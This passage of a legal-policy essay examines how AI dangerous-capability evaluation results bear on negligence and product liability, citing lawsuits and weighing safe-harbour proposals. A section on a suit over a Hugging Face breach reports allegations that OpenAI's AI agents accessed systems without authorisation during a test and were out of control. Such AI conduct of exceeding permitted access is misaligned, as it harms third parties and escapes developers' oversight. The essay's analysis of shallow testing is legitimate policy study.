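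Nobody could defend those exact percentages, but they show how the notes change the case while the score stays the same. Even with the good file, the hospitals could argue that the safeguards were cheap and that a careful developer would have added them whatever the test result.

**Causation.** The poor file doesn't guarantee that the hospitals win. Suppose their expert reruns the test on the stored model with the larger budget, and it scores 56%. The hospitals still have to prove that safeguards would have followed, that these would have stopped this group, and that the group would not have succeeded with a different model. If the chances are 95%, 70% and 70%, the chance that all three hold is about 47%, just short of "more likely than not". Jurors usually weigh a story as a whole instead of multiplying probabilities, but the developer's lawyers could show them the calculation. The lawyers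 would also have reason to introduce competitors' cyber scores to show that the criminals had alternatives.

With the good file, the hospitals would also have to identify a better test that a reasonable developer would have run, and show that the model would have reached the cut-off on it.

**Foreseeability.** The developer might argue that it isn't responsible because the criminals chose to attack. This argument is weak when the release was careless precisely because it risked that kind of crime. By testing for cyber misuse, the developer showed that it had foreseen the risk.

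In the EU, the injured patients would have to persuade the court that a model able to break into hospitals, sold without safeguards, lacked the safety the public can expect. They would not have to prove carelessness. The developer could argue that its model, like a kitchen knife, is not defective just because someone can use it to do harm. If the model was defective, the attackers' part in the harm would not reduce the developer's liability to the patients. The good file would help with the state-of-knowledge defence, but only if no accessible technique would have exposed the ability. The poor file would probably defeat that defence, because an engineer had already named such a technique.

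### Why a fail proves more than a pass

A fail, meaning a score at or above the cut-off, is strong evidence in a lawsuit that the developer knew about the danger. A finding that the developer "cannot rule out" a capability is also strong evidence of this, because negligence depends on what risks a careful person would have guarded against, not on certainty. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. A developer in that position would have great difficulty convincing a jury later that it had not considered the possibility.

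A pass is much weaker evidence that the ability was absent. It helps the developer mainly by showing that the developer tested for the ability, and how much it helps depends on how thorough the testing was.

Knowing about a danger doesn't by itself make a developer liable. A developer that records a fail, adds strong safeguards and then suffers a clever attack has good evidence that it took care. The same record is most damaging if the developer released the model without safeguards. In California, a plaintiff can win punitive damages on top of compensation by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that the defendant consciously disregarded other people's safety.

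### What plaintiffs have pleaded

No court appears to have decided what an evaluation score proves in a suit for damages. But plaintiffs have begun to use developers' test results, starting with *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide filed in California in August 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint* cites OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, which their son used. In a category on self-harm instructions, GPT-4o had scored 100% on single prompts but 73.5% in conversations of several turns. The parents allege that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts, although it had designed the model for long conversations, and that it had compressed months of planned testing into a week. To show that OpenAI knew safeguards can weaken in long exchanges, they quote a later OpenAI post acknowledging it.

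These are allegations, and they concern how a model handles a vulnerable user, not a dangerous capability, but the argument would easily apply to dangerous-capability evaluations too. Messick would call the alleged flaw construct underrepresentation.

OpenAI denies liability. In its filing, quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it blames the harm at least partly on the boy's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. The newsletter Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable* observes that the complaint quotes none of the model's efforts to steer him towards help, and warns that a single verdict could set a sweeping precedent.

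In October 2026, eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI, partly over insufficient safety testing, and Iowa brought a separate count about the company's testing of autonomous agents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Oregon sued on 17 November for at least $2 billion. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026) reports that Oregon relies on an outside group's test, in which ChatGPT for Teens offered no crisis resource in response to 25% of more than 200 prompts that called for one. Because outsiders can run such tests, a developer can't keep this kind of evidence out of a case by doing less testing of its own.

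In another case, the evaluation itself is the alleged wrong. On 29 September 2026 Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The group accuses OpenAI of breaking California's anti-hacking law and asks the court to bar further unauthorised access, but does not seek damages. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group quotes OpenAI's own account of the test and cites AB 316, a California law that stops a company from defending itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm on its own. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the group also alleges OpenAI already knew its agents were out of control. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

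### Whether liability discourages testing

In *Raine*, the plaintiffs could use the score from OpenAI's more realistic test to challenge the score from its older one. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer not to retest old models, publish comparisons or let engineers write down their doubts. Developers could also route sensitive evaluations through their lawyers, hoping that legal privilege would keep the results secret.

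But ignorance is a poor defence, because negligence covers what a developer should have known. A plaintiff can argue that failing to test was itself careless, and a developer that ran no tests has no results to show a jury. The EU's presumption against defendants who don't disclose evidence has a similar effect. The AI Act and developers' own frameworks also require testing.

These replies show that developers have good reason to test, but not that they have good reason to test thoroughly. A cursory test that ends in a clean pass satisfies a vague duty and leaves no awkward records. Liability therefore probably does little to reduce the number of evaluations but discourages the extra run that might turn a pass into a fail. The Hand formula gives developers a reason to do that run only if a plaintiff can discover that they skipped it.

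In American law, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 addresses a similar problem. It bars plaintiffs from using repairs made or safeguards added after an accident to prove negligence, partly because defendants might otherwise delay these changes. Courts have often declined to extend the rule to the investigations and tests that led to them.

### What a safe harbour would do

A safe harbour protects a defendant from some or all liability if it meets conditions set in advance. Ohio adopted one for data breaches in 2018, giving companies a defence to certain claims if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. A version for AI could give developers immunity, or only a presumption of reasonable care that plaintiffs could rebut. A narrower version would keep the liability rules the same but stop plaintiffs from using voluntary test results as evidence.

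Supporters can argue that legal protection would let evaluators look for the worst result without producing evidence for future plaintiffs to use. They can also argue that it would make risks easier to insure and let smaller developers know what is expected of them.

The case against granting immunity for a low score rests on the weakness of the tests. A false pass would leave victims without compensation as well as without protection, and developers would have a strong reason to choose tests that their models pass. A fixed list of tests would also go out of date quickly. Hand's reasoning about the tugs would not apply, because a developer that had done everything on the list would be safe from liability even if the whole industry had lagged in its precautions. An evidence shield would have a different drawback, since it would hide the notes that separate the good file from the poor one in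 the hospital case.

A safe harbour that protected developers for testing rigorously, whatever the result, would avoid the worst of these incentives. It could require developers to match the attackers' token budget, have an outside party repeat the test, and promptly disclose bad results to a regulator. A developer would lose the protection if it ignored a fail, or kept selling the model unchanged after someone showed that the test had missed the ability. In the hospital case, these conditions would protect only the developer with the good file, while a safe harbour that required only that the developer had run its own 50 tasks would protect both.

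A presumption of reasonable care would suit this design better than full immunity, because the injured patients could still try to show that the testing was inadequate. EU countries have less freedom to experiment, because Article 15 of the directive bars national law from limiting or excluding a manufacturer's liability to the injured person. A national safe harbour could therefore cover only claims outside the directive, such as those brought by the hospitals.
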